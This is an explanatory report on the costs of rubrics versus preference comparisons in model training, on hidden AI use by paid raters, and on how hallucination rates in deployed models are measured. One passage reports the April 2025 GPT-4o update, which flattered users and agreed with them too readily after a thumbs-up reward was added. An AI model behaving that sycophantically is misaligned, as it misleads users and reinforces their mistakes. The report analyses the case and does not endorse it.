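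### When facts or models change

A new medical guideline can make a rubric wrong. If 5% of the 4,000 rubrics went out of date, rewriting them would cost $4,000 at the original price. Finding them could cost more, because an expert who spent two minutes checking each of the 4,000 rubrics at $100 an hour would take about 133 hours and cost about $13,300.

Replacing 5% of the comparisons would cost $7,500, plus the cost of retraining the preference model. But a comparison usually records only which answer the rater preferred, so it's hard to tell which choices depended on a fact that has since changed. A claim checker needs no new labels if the sources it searches are up to date.

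A new model makes a bigger difference to the cost. According to Lambert, preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, since models differ in how they write. The developers of Llama 2 collected their preference data in 14 stages. In the example, buying fresh comparisons for each of five successive models would cost $750,000, while keeping the same rubrics and paying only for new gradings would cost $130,000.

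Under these assumptions, even rubrics that cost $200 each would eventually be cheaper than the comparisons. They would still be more expensive after five models, at a total of $850,000, but after six they would total $860,000, compared with $900,000 for the comparisons.

But rubrics also become less useful as a model improves, because its answers to a question may all meet the same criteria, and equal scores give GRPO no training signal. If experts had to rewrite half of the rubrics at $200 each for every new model, the update would cost $400,000 before any grading, and rubrics would never catch up on cost. The developer would also have to audit the grader again on the new model's answers, whichever model wrote the rubrics.

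### What developers disclose

Companies disclose much less about their deployed models than researchers do about their experiments. OpenAI and DeepSeek described how they made preference pairs for GPT-4 and R1, but Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data used for the latest models is unknown. Academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well as human ones, yet Lambert notes that leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

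AI developers are still paying for human feedback. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on internal documents, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, then rates and critiques several answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The contractors work from written guides. According to one, an answer should show an understanding of the user's intent, give helpful and accurate assistance, and have a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Accuracy is one of several criteria, as it was for InstructGPT's labelers. Cox's article doesn't establish how much weight OpenAI gives to accuracy or how it uses the ratings in training.

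System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, devote little space to hallucination. The hallucination chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about one page long and has a single section, on performance in cases that users flagged. The chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is almost 30 pages long. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same single section on hallucinations.

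A test built from user flags uses human feedback for measurement. Its advantage over trivia is that it reflects real questions, but it contains only errors that somebody noticed. It can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on each of 1,000 questions, and users flag all 100 of its errors. If the same model answered those 100 questions again, with the same 10% chance each time, it would get only about 10 wrong, so a new model with 10 errors would be no improvement. For a fair comparison, the developer has to rerun the old model on the flagged questions too.

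### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

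This is good evidence that ratings from ordinary users can push a model toward pleasing them. It's weaker evidence about hallucination, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation didn't include a count of false statements. Pleasing users and hallucination overlap when a user is mistaken and the model agrees. A user who doesn't know the answer to their question is also poorly placed to give a false answer a thumbs down.

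Human feedback from contractors is also used to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to documents that Cox obtained. Unlike users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the contractors have instructions on what to look for.

### Raters who use AI

Some people paid to supply human judgment have used a chatbot to produce it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two knew of people who had lost work for doing so. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

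These accounts are anonymous and can't show what share of the labels AI produced. AI use is also hard to detect. According to an internal document, reviewers should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Warning signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast completion. These signs are easier to spot in a written critique than in a choice between two answers.

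An AI-assisted label isn't necessarily worse, since models can catch hallucinations that experts miss. But the developer pays for independent human judgments and doesn't know which labels are neither independent nor human.

If two of three raters paste the answer into the same chatbot and submit its verdict, that verdict always decides the majority vote. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, so is the majority, compared with 10.4% of the time for three independent raters who are each wrong 20% of the time.

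A summary from Lambert's publisher, Manning, gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. This understates human bias, given how the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study rated assertive text. Still, if the rule is roughly right, hidden AI use replaces errors that average out with errors that don't.

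It can also spoil an audit. If an automatic grader really agrees with people 80% of the time, but 30% of the "human" labels are copies of that grader's own verdicts, the measured agreement will be

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 86\%$$

The developer would conclude that the grader was better than it is.

Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others rate the same material. That is probably right for one person. If honest choices were right 80% of the time and 5% of raters always reversed theirs, the share of correct labels would fall only to 77%.

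### How often deployed models guess

The widest public comparison of hallucination in current models is AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of difficult factual questions with short answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

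Another language model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main measure is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. The formula excludes right answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false.

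In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. From this score and the hallucination rates, one can calculate how often three of these models were wrong. The last column shows the score with the penalty for a wrong answer tripled.

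| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Overall score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |

Opus gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon but also many more right ones, so it scored slightly higher when errors and right answers counted equally. Whether this is desirable depends on how serious an error is, as in Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule. Opus may well be the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers.

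The rates also depend heavily on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A month later, Argon's rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%. Between the two reports, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The corrections might explain why Argon's rate fell more than Astra's. If a model answers only when it is sure, faulty reference answers could account for a large part of its few apparent errors.

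The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Comparisons with 2025 are therefore rough, but the direction is encouraging. Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, and only three of their 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Everyday rates should be lower still, since most people ask easier questions and many chatbots can search the web.

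### Why the gaps can't settle the comparison

A low rate could come from the text a model learned from, the score its developer gives to abstaining, or closer adherence to the instruction to abstain, so it doesn't establish that Google has found a better training signal than OpenAI. Moon's small models, for instance, abstained far more often after a change in the wording of the prompt.

Rates also vary within companies. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and Carbon's is seven points higher than Argon's. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the training signal changed between those releases.

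The TruthRL experiments by Wei and colleagues show that the score for abstaining can by itself have a large effect on hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate without search documents, calculated with the AA-Omniscience formula, was 100% when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer and 30% when it scored 0. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon, and both Llama versions used pre-defined criteria.

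A developer could produce a similar gap with human feedback by telling raters to prefer "I don't know" to an answer they can't confirm. To credit either signal with reducing hallucination, outsiders would need to know how each model was rewarded for abstaining and its hallucination rate before and after each training stage. OpenAI published these rates for InstructGPT in 2022.
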